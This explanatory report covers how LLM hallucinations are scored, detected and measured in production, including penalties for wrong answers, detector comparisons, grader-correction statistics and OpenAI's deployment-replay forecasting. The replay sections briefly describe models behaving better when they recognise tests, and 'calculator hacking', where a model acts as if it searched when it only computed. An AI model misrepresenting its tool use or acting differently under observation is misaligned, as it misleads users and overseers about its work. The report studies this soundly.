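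At t = 0 the penalty is 0, which is ordinary accuracy. Answering then raises the expected score at any confidence above zero, and even a random guess at a birthday adds 1/365 of a point on average. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2; the 2026 version corrects it.) If an assistant is 60% sure that the notice period is eight weeks, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90% the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 points, so it should answer.

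Most influential tests use t = 0. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and his co-authors examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a grader scores replies out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, as a reply that doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

The effect is visible on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it without telling them any scoring rule. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The scores below, in points per 100 questions, are calculated from those results.

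| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (t = 0) | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |

o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Its earlier, lower accuracy therefore seems to have come from abstaining, not from having less knowledge than o4-mini.

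### Telling the model the rule

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add a proposal to state the penalty in the question, which they call an *open rubric*, and to do so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests.

They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. When the prompt stated no rule, this check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5's accuracy, for example, fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped the check. With a penalty of 1 point per error, however, the check raised GPT-5's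 average score per question from 0.05 to 0.28 and also improved the other three models' scores.

Even without the check, explaining the scoring rule in the prompt raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the rule was equivalent to a 1-point penalty. But the models were still overconfident. Under rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

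With an open rubric, the check improved the score at every penalty, including zero. But abstaining was pointless at zero, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. Part of the apparent benefit of open rubrics therefore comes from this change in procedure, which a developer could also make on an ordinary accuracy test. The researchers would probably reply that a model can only switch between the two procedures if the prompt states which one scores better.

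Critics can also object that real users don't state a penalty. An employee who asks about parental leave won't add that a mistake loses three points. Kalai and colleagues accept that a test without a stated rule is closer to real use. Such a test can also show whether a model judges for itself how serious an error would be. They still argue for stating the rule, because the harm from an error varies too much for one hidden penalty to be fair. A wrong expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong weight limit for a lift could be dangerous. The net score on AA-Omniscience, for instance, applies the same 50% threshold to every question. Testing at several stated penalties would show whether a model can adjust to them.

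Another worry is that penalties reward abstaining. A model that always abstains scores zero, which at a penalty of 3 beats both models in the table. This has been less of a problem in practice. Among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, the most cautious still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. Publishing accuracy alongside the penalised score would also expose a model that always abstains. The complaint that right, wrong and abstained are too few categories is harder to answer. "I think it may be twelve" fits none of them well, and a date that is wrong by a day is penalised as heavily as one that is wrong by a century. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not solve this.

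The evidence for the wider claim, that accuracy scores help hallucination persist, is also indirect. The experiment shows that an accuracy score would discourage one useful method, but not that any developer rejected such a method for that reason. The incentives have begun to change. Anthropic now publishes net scores in its system cards, and the Intelligence Index gives some weight to avoiding hallucinations, though half as much as it gives to accuracy.

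### Tests without web search

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test, meaning that the model must answer from what it learned in training, without a search engine or documents. Anthropic's system card follows the same rule. Jackson and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that stored knowledge still matters when tools are available, because a model that doesn't recognise a term or an acronym will search for the wrong thing. But a closed-book rate is a poor predictor for a product that looks things up, such as the company's assistant. The rates on user conversations reported later also cover a different and usually easier mix of questions.

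The tendency to guess may carry over to models with search. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that search reduces hallucinations, but when it finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or abstain, and scoring by accuracy still favours guessing. Abstentions are also more useful in a product with search, because the software can respond to one by looking up the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 could suit such systems for this reason. It answered only 16% of the original questions correctly, but gave wrong answers to just 26% of the rest.

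## Detecting hallucinations in a running system

Production traffic has no reference answers, so a detector has to rely on other evidence, such as the web, the retrieved documents, a second model's judgement, repeated answers from the same model, the model's internal activity or a complaint from the employee using the system.

Most automatic detectors give each reply a score. Researchers usually report how well these scores work as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A company can't work out from the AUC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the score at which it chooses to flag a reply.

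### Checking claims one by one

A long reply can be mostly right but contain one false claim, so some detectors check each claim separately. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes two well-known examples, FActScore and SAFE. A language model first splits the reply into claims, so "You must give eight weeks' notice, and your manager has to approve the dates" becomes two claims. Software then searches for evidence on each claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it.

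Checking each claim in a reply through searches and model calls requires only the reply's text, so it works with any closed model. But it is slow and expensive, because a single sentence can produce tens of claims and each one takes several searches and model calls. The check therefore can't keep up with a reply as it appears on screen.

Obeso and colleagues used a related procedure to label training data. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out names, dates, citations and other specific items in long replies and marked each as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be labeled a hallucination. To test the procedure, they planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It found 729 of them (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. It is also poorly suited to errors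 about relationships, such as attributing a real regulation to the wrong ministry, because the reply contains no invented name.

For the company assistant, a web check helps only with questions about public matters such as employment law. The firm's leave policy is not on the web, so the check would mark most correct answers about it as lacking information.

### Checking a reply against its documents

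A grounding check uses the documents the assistant retrieved instead of a web search. The last step often uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which *HalluScan* (2026) describes as a model trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If the handbook page says eight weeks, it entails "eight weeks" and contradicts "twelve weeks". The page doesn't mention adoption leave, so it neither entails nor contradicts a claim about it.

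The company's software already holds both the reply and the documents, so it can run the check with one model call for each pair of claim and passage. The check detects only faithfulness errors, which are claims the retrieved documents don't support. It therefore passes an answer copied from an outdated handbook, or one copied from the page on a different kind of leave because retrieval returned the wrong page.

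### A second model as grader

A model grader is the easiest detector to set up because it needs only a prompt. It uses about one model call per reply and can check for problems that an NLI model's labels don't cover. *HalluScan* warns that the grader can also hallucinate.

How well a model detects hallucinations varies widely between models. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models for his own biography and marked the errors himself. He then gave five models the biographies with a list of known false statements and asked which ones appeared. GPT-4o-mini found 34% of the errors, and 25% of its reports were correct. Gemini 3 Pro Preview found 87.5%, and 99% of its reports were correct. The test covered only one man's biography, and it was easier than detection in real use because the graders already had the list of errors.

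A capable grader can be useless if nothing acts on its findings. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations of five to nine user turns, and people read the full transcripts. In one batch, the automatic quality gate caught two of the nine recurring problems the readers found. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, but the readers confirmed 23 defects. Recurring problems included items in the cart that the customer never ordered and orders that went through without a clear confirmation.

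The grader had detected many such problems. It wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, but the scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), and the grader filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The result of 0 out of 23 therefore measures the gate, and is weak evidence of how well a model can grade.

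Zhang and colleagues also found that detection got worse as the evidence spread over more turns. The same problem could arise with the company assistant. An employee might mention at the start that she works through an agency, and six messages later the assistant might quote the rule for permanent staff. A grader that is given only the last reply and the handbook page would pass that answer.

### Agreement among repeated samples

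If a model answers the same question several times and the answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong. SelfCheckGPT uses this to detect hallucinations. In the version that *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) describes, the software collects extra answers to the question and uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to find the share that contradict the original answer.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A model then sorts them into clusters, placing two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Eight weeks" and "You need to give 8 weeks' notice" go into the same cluster. If P(Cᵢ) is the probability of cluster i, then

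$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i)$$

The full method computes P(Cᵢ) from the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. For closed models, where these probabilities aren't available, a simpler version uses the share of answers in each cluster instead. It performed about as well.

Suppose the assistant answers "eight weeks" six times, "twelve weeks" three times and "ten weeks" once. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and ln 10 (about 2.30) if all ten differed.

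For each question, the model must generate about eleven answers instead of one, and the answers must then be compared. Longer replies take more work. Farquhar and colleagues split them into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to the original model. Grouping answers by meaning can also cause false alarms. In one of their examples, some answers gave the year a television service launched and others gave the exact date. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported uncertainty.

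Semantic entropy's main weakness is that it misses consistent errors. If the retrieved handbook is out of date, all ten answers will be "eight weeks" and the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that change from one sample to the next, and they say it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

Semantic entropy averaged an AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wording. It did less well in later tests. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) notes that many studies of detectors had labelled answers right or wrong by their word overlap with a reference answer. It used GPT-4o-mini as the grader instead. On questions from Google searches, answered by a small Mistral model, this change lowered the AUC of semantic entropy from 0.84 to 0.73. The AUC of perplexity, which measures how low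 a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as semantic entropy or better.

Semantic entropy's performance also depends on the type of question. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that, with the small model Llama 3.2 3B, its AUC was 0.88 on trivia, 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on medical ones. Obeso and colleagues tested a version adapted to long replies on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, and its AUC on health questions was only 0.60.

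### Probes on internal activations

As a model produces each token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads this list and estimates whether the token belongs to a hallucination:

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here **h**ᵢ is the hidden state at token i, training on labelled examples sets the weights **w** and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a probability. The probe adds almost no computation and can flag a possible hallucination mid-sentence. But it needs the hidden states, which only the vendor can access in a closed model, so the company could use a probe only if it ran an open model itself.

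Obeso and colleagues trained probes on about 25,000 labelled replies. On long factual replies from Llama 3.3 70B, a plain probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a probe trained together with small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy reached 0.71. The better probe scored 0.91 on health questions from a dataset it was not trained on, and 0.88 on mathematics problems.

Even so, the researchers do not consider the probes ready for production. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the non-hallucinated items, the better probe caught about 71% of the hallucinated ones on the health questions. The researchers also had models stop and abstain whenever a token's score crossed a threshold, but when this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too. The AUCs were calculated using labels from the web-search procedure, which missed a fifth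 of the planted errors when it was tested.

Other probes have failed completely on unfamiliar data. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained probes on RAGTruth, a collection of document-based replies in which people had marked the hallucinations. The best probe had an AUC of 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51, almost chance, on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

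They found a likely reason in the training data. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its replies when turning structured data into prose, but in only about half when answering questions or writing summaries. A rule that simply flags every structured-data reply has an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the best published detector they compared. A probe can therefore score well on RAGTruth by recognising the task.

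*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Probes for truth and lying scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they had been trained on, but one of them scored about 0.28 on other kinds, well below chance. Probes trained on every kind at once scored high on all of them, but this did not test them on unfamiliar data. Obeso's health questions were probably closer to his probes' training data, since they also called for long answers with many checkable facts. Probes that his team trained only on short answers lost about 0.10 of AUC on long ones. The company would be wise to train any probe on its own labelled traffic and to test it again when the assistant takes on a new kind of task.

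*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table gives AUCs for five of the detectors on replies from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | What it needs | Question answering | Answers from documents | Summaries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | Text | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | Repeated samples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
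| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples and token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe | Hidden states | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Perplexity can be calculated from a single reply with almost no extra computation, yet it matched or beat the methods that need several replies. No detector did well on summaries. The table overstates how well the probe works, because Li and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of the same datasets. Semantic entropy did much worse than in the original study, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions. They also used GPT-4o-mini to label the replies. It was the weakest of Monperrus's five graders, although here it had reference answers.

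### Reports from users

A "report a problem" button needs no access to the model and takes little work apart from reading the reports. But people ask the assistant about things they don't know, so they may not recognize a wrong answer. An employee who reads that she must give twelve weeks' notice, when the rule is eight, has no reason to complain. Some users will also report a correct answer because they dislike the policy it describes. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of the number of errors, but confirmed reports are a good source of difficult test cases, and OpenAI uses them for this purpose.

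### From flags to a hallucination rate

Suppose the assistant gives 4,000 replies in a month, about as many as in the Bloomberg pilot, and the grounding check flags 12% of them. The hallucination rate, as a share of all replies, could be higher or lower than 12%, because the check misses some hallucinations and flags some sound replies. Its *sensitivity*, s, is the share of hallucinated replies that it flags. Its *specificity*, c, is the share of sound replies that it leaves alone. If r is the true rate, the share of replies flagged is

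$$f = s\,r + (1-c)(1-r)$$

and solving for r gives

$$r = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/0.75, or about 9.3%, which is 373 hallucinated replies. The check found 299 of them, missed 75 and wrongly flagged 181 sound replies.

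If the true rate were 1%, only 40 of the 4,000 replies would be hallucinated. The check would flag 32 of those, along with 198 (5%) of the 3,960 sound replies. Only 32 of the 230 flags, about 14%, would be correct, so a reviewer would read about seven flagged replies for each real error. Counting every flag as a hallucination would give a rate of 5.8%, nearly six times the true rate.

The correction is unreliable when the grader is poor. Its denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth, and as it shrinks, errors in the inputs have a larger effect on the corrected rate. The ordering agent's gate flagged no conversations, so its J was zero and no formula could recover the defect rate. Even a good grader can produce an impossible result. If the grounding check flagged 4% of replies, the corrected rate would be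 −1.3%, which would mean that the true rate was very low or the estimate of specificity was slightly wrong.

### How many human labels the correction needs

The company can learn s and c only by having people label a set of replies and comparing their labels with the grader's. Each quantity needs its own labels. Sensitivity comes from replies that people found to be hallucinated, and specificity from those they found to be sound. Let n be the number of replies graded automatically, m_h the number of hallucinated replies with human labels and m_s the number of sound ones. Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate, rewritten with hallucination as the thing to detect, is

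$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + r^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_h} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_s}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times its square root. When hallucinations are rare, r² is tiny and (1 − r)² is close to 1, so almost everything depends on specificity. If the true specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would fall from 9.3% to 6.8%. If the true sensitivity were 0.72 instead of 0.80, a much larger mistake, the rate would rise only to 10.4%. For the company's 4,000 replies, the formula gives these margins:

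| Sound replies labelled | Hallucinated replies labelled | Margin around 9.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±5.4 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±5.3 points |
| 400 | 100 | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | ±2.3 points |

With a few hundred labels, the company can tell a hallucination rate of 9% from one of 15%, but that is too few for an assistant that rarely hallucinates. At a true rate of 1%, even 1,000 sound replies leave a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the company couldn't tell 1% from 3%.

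Hallucinated replies are harder to collect than sound ones. At a hallucination rate of 9.3%, people would have to read about 1,070 random replies to find 100 hallucinated ones. If the hallucinated replies all came from those the grader had flagged, the grader would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. The company could plant errors in sound replies, as Obeso and colleagues did, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

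If people label 1,000 random replies, the company might not need the grader to estimate the hallucination rate. Reporting the share of those replies that are hallucinated gives a margin of ±1.8 points, while using the same labels to correct the grader gives ±2.4. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, Lee and colleagues also found that none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to beat using the human labels directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

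The grader is worth using when the company can reuse the human labels that correct its scores. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), human labels cost about 16 times as much as a grader's scores. The same correction will still be valid next month if the hallucination rate has changed, as long as s and c have not. When the study tested such changes, the correction had an average bias below 0.007, while the study's own method, which uses labels more efficiently, was off by as much as 0.14.

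The condition that s and c stay the same is easy to break. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a paper made similar points. The grader's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94, but none of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers. The study applied the figures to such pairs anyway, calling this a "plausible but untested assumption".

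Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a similar assumption and found a case where it fails. Mistral Large graded biology answers from two small models, with a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using a single set of labels for both models made the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. If the company switches the assistant to a new model, it therefore needs new labels before it can say whether the hallucination rate went down.

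Another family of methods, prediction-powered inference, starts from the hallucination rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's scores on all traffic and on that sample. Fiedler found it steadier than the Rogan–Gladen correction when J is low. But Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the labelled sample has a different rate from the traffic, for example because the company sought out hallucinated replies to label.

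### Why agreement with humans is not enough

Developers often report how often a grader agrees with people. Agreement combines the two quantities that the correction needs into one:

$$A = s\,r + c\,(1-r)$$

When 9.3% of replies contain hallucinations, the grounding check agrees with human labellers on 93.6% of replies. A grader that never flags a sound reply but catches only 31% of hallucinations has the same agreement rate, even though it flags about 3% of replies and the grounding check flags 12%. When hallucinations are rare, a worse grader can even have a higher agreement rate. If 1% of replies contain hallucinations, a grader that never flags anything agrees with labellers on 99% of replies, compared with 94.9% for the grounding check.

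Obeso and colleagues published both an agreement rate and error rates for their web-search labeller. It agreed with a human annotator on 84% of 50 items, but it missed a fifth of the planted errors and flagged about one sound item in six. Neither error rate can be worked out from the agreement rate alone. The company should therefore ask a vendor how many hallucinated replies the grader flagged and how many sound replies it passed, with the total for each. It should then check both counts on its own traffic, because a vendor's test set is unlikely to contain staff handbooks that contradict each other.

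## Error rates measured on real use

Only OpenAI can draw a random sample of ChatGPT's replies and have people label them, so most of the evidence about ChatGPT's errors in everyday use comes from OpenAI's own publications. These rely on three kinds of sample, which are used to answer different questions.

| Sample | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Representative traffic: conversations drawn at random from everyday use | How often users of that product meet an error | Error rates for customers or requests left out of the sample |
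| User-flagged conversations: those in which a user reported an error | Whether a new model repeats known errors, and which of two models copes better with hard cases | How often errors occur in everyday use |
| Replayed conversations: old ones in which a new model writes the next reply | How often the new model will fail, before anyone uses it | How people will use the new model once they have it |

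### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Each model generated replies to these prompts for the test, with web browsing switched on. A grading model, also with web access, picked out the factual claims in each reply and checked them for minor and major errors.

The first three columns of figures below are OpenAI's. The last is calculated from them.

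| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3, the reasoning model before it | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5 main, the faster version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, the fast model before it | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

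The first two columns look alike for GPT-5 Thinking, but they measure different things. If 7.2 correct claims make up 95.5% of the claims in an average response, the response contains about 7.5 claims. If each claim had a 4.5% chance of being wrong, whatever the others were, the share of responses with at least one error would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.045)^{7.5} \approx 0.29$$

The published 4.8% is so much lower mainly because it counts only responses with a major error, while the 4.5% also includes minor errors. In an answer about parental leave, a wrong notice period might be a major error, and a wrong date for when the policy began might be a minor one.

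The share of responses with any error is probably below 29%, because errors tend to cluster in the same responses. For example, a model that has confused two regulations will get several claims wrong in one reply and none in the next. OpenAI's figures are consistent with any share from 4.8%, if every response with an error also had a major one, to 34%, if no response had more than one error. The card doesn't report the actual share, which an employee needs to judge whether she can trust a whole answer.

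OpenAI checked the grader by asking people to judge the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. If the sample was random, this can't explain all the disagreements. The grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong, so on at least 12% of claims the people must have marked an error where the grader did not mark one. Perhaps the sample contained extra claims that the grader had flagged. Outsiders can't correct the 4.5% for the grader's mistakes with only an agreement rate.

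The comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate, because the same grader marked all four. The size of the improvement depended on the prompts. GPT-5 Thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on LongFact and FActScore, public tests that ask for detailed accounts of people, places and ideas, but only 2.8 times fewer on the production prompts. A buyer who had seen only the public results would have expected too large an improvement in real use, though part of the gap may come from the different grading procedure OpenAI used for the public tests.

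The rates also depend on web access. Without it, GPT-5 Thinking got 40% of the questions on SimpleQA wrong.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's 2026 system cards rely heavily on conversations in which users flagged an error. They report whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one.

A model's overall rate of factual errors and the rate at which it repeats reported errors can change by different amounts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated reported errors significantly less often. A larger share of its errors must therefore have been ones that nobody had reported. A developer who tracked only repeated errors would have overestimated the overall improvement.

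A test built from flagged conversations also favours the newer model. Suppose an old and a new model each get about 10% of questions wrong, but not the same ones. Users of the old model flag some of its errors, and the new model answers most of those questions correctly. Questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong never enter the test, because nobody had a reason to flag them. The new model therefore looks much better, although the two are equally accurate. Running the old model again on the flagged questions, as OpenAI does, corrects for errors it made only by chance, but not for those it makes every time.

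In August, OpenAI updated the models behind ChatGPT and tested them on a wider selection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, describes three sets of prompts:

- conversations typical of the fact-heavy part of ChatGPT's traffic
- conversations that users had flagged
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but by only about 30% on the other two sets. The August comparison is with a different model from July's, one built for quick replies, so these much larger reductions are not directly comparable with the "slightly fewer" errors reported in July. OpenAI warns that none of the rates reflects how common errors are in production. Even the first set leaves out the many conversations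 in which people ask for a poem or a rewritten email.

The September card for GPT-6 Astra went back to testing only on flagged conversations. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the settings that give the model the least time to reason. Two cards from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list only this test under hallucinations. A test of this kind does not provide an update to the 4.5% and 4.8% figures from August 2025.

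### The changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra gave a hallucination rate that changed twice in little more than a day. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate was 4.2% on the afternoon of 3 September, 2% by 5:20 p.m. that day, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. These changes raised Astra's improvement over Sol from 66% to 79%, then returned it to 66%.

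OpenAI's general explanation, noise of a few percentage points, may be adequate for a mathematics score near 98%, but two points is almost half of a 4.2% hallucination rate.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card contained "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell whether chance could explain the revision. With 500 items, the margin of error around 4.2% would be about 1.8 percentage points, and a second run could conceivably come out at 2%. With 5,000 items, the margin would be 0.6 points, and the revision must have had another cause, such as a change in the model's settings or in how OpenAI counted errors.

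The announcement also included a note that its scores were the highest reached at any level of reasoning effort. If that applied to the hallucination rate too, 4.2% was the result at Astra's best setting, and people using a faster setting may see more errors.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate also fell from 12.2% to 4.2%". If the 4.2% came from the test on flagged conversations, it isn't a production rate, though readers of the news could easily have taken it for one. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the model, whose *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, so the September figures no longer describe the latest Astra.

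### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A vendor would like to know the production rate before release, when it can still fix the model. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company had begun to estimate such rates by replaying old conversations. The full account is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method has five steps:

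1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to each message, which they call the prefix, and delete what followed.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described.
4. The researchers fix a grader's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
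5. After release, the same graders, with the same instructions, label real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Keeping the graders unchanged matters because a change in their instructions could make a forecast look right or wrong regardless of what the model did. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, the forecast rate can still match the measured rate, although both are too low.

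A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. Replaying conversations also reduces this risk, because the model rarely identifies them as tests. When asked to tell tests from real traffic, GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. For six groups of conventional evaluations, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%.

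Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT models released between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 of which concern content that OpenAI forbids or sensitive conversations. The others include false claims about tools and finished work. To score a forecast, they divided the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller:

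$$\text{error factor} = \max\left(\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{actual}}},\ \frac{r_{\text{actual}}}{r_{\text{forecast}}}\right)$$

A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies is off by a factor of 2 whether the actual rate is 5 or 20.

They compared the replay with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both were used to predict whether a given kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with the next model. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the usual test 7 times (54%). When smaller changes are included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

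The gap between 92% and 54% is less impressive than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, on which no model failed the test. The test therefore showed no change in those cases, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. The 13 cases also cover only content such as hate speech and sexual material. The difficult prompts had no equivalent test for false statements, so the comparison gives no direct evidence about hallucination.

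The replay found it harder to beat a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would behave exactly like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay did better than this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but slightly worse on average. It was more useful when behaviour changed a lot, with a smaller error factor in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had moved by at least half. Developers most need to know about these cases, although nobody knows in advance which they will be.

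The largest forecasting error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum, then behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, 21 times as many. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations matched production, any remaining difference had to come from the software around the model. Differences in that software accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production software, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

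That diagnosis is encouraging because engineers can fix software, and OpenAI says it has since fixed the main fault it suspected. While preparing the July card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and found a median error factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deceptive and similar behaviour. But it could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what actually happened, because the method had changed too much since it made them.

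Agents are harder to replay because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model can't be allowed to delete real files in a test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. When a model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model had no such access, that figure fell to 11.6%.

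### Whose conversations the forecasts cover

The sample included only the "Thinking" versions of the models. It left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex and the API that other companies use to build products. It also left out temporary chats, all conversations with attached files, OpenAI's own staff, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

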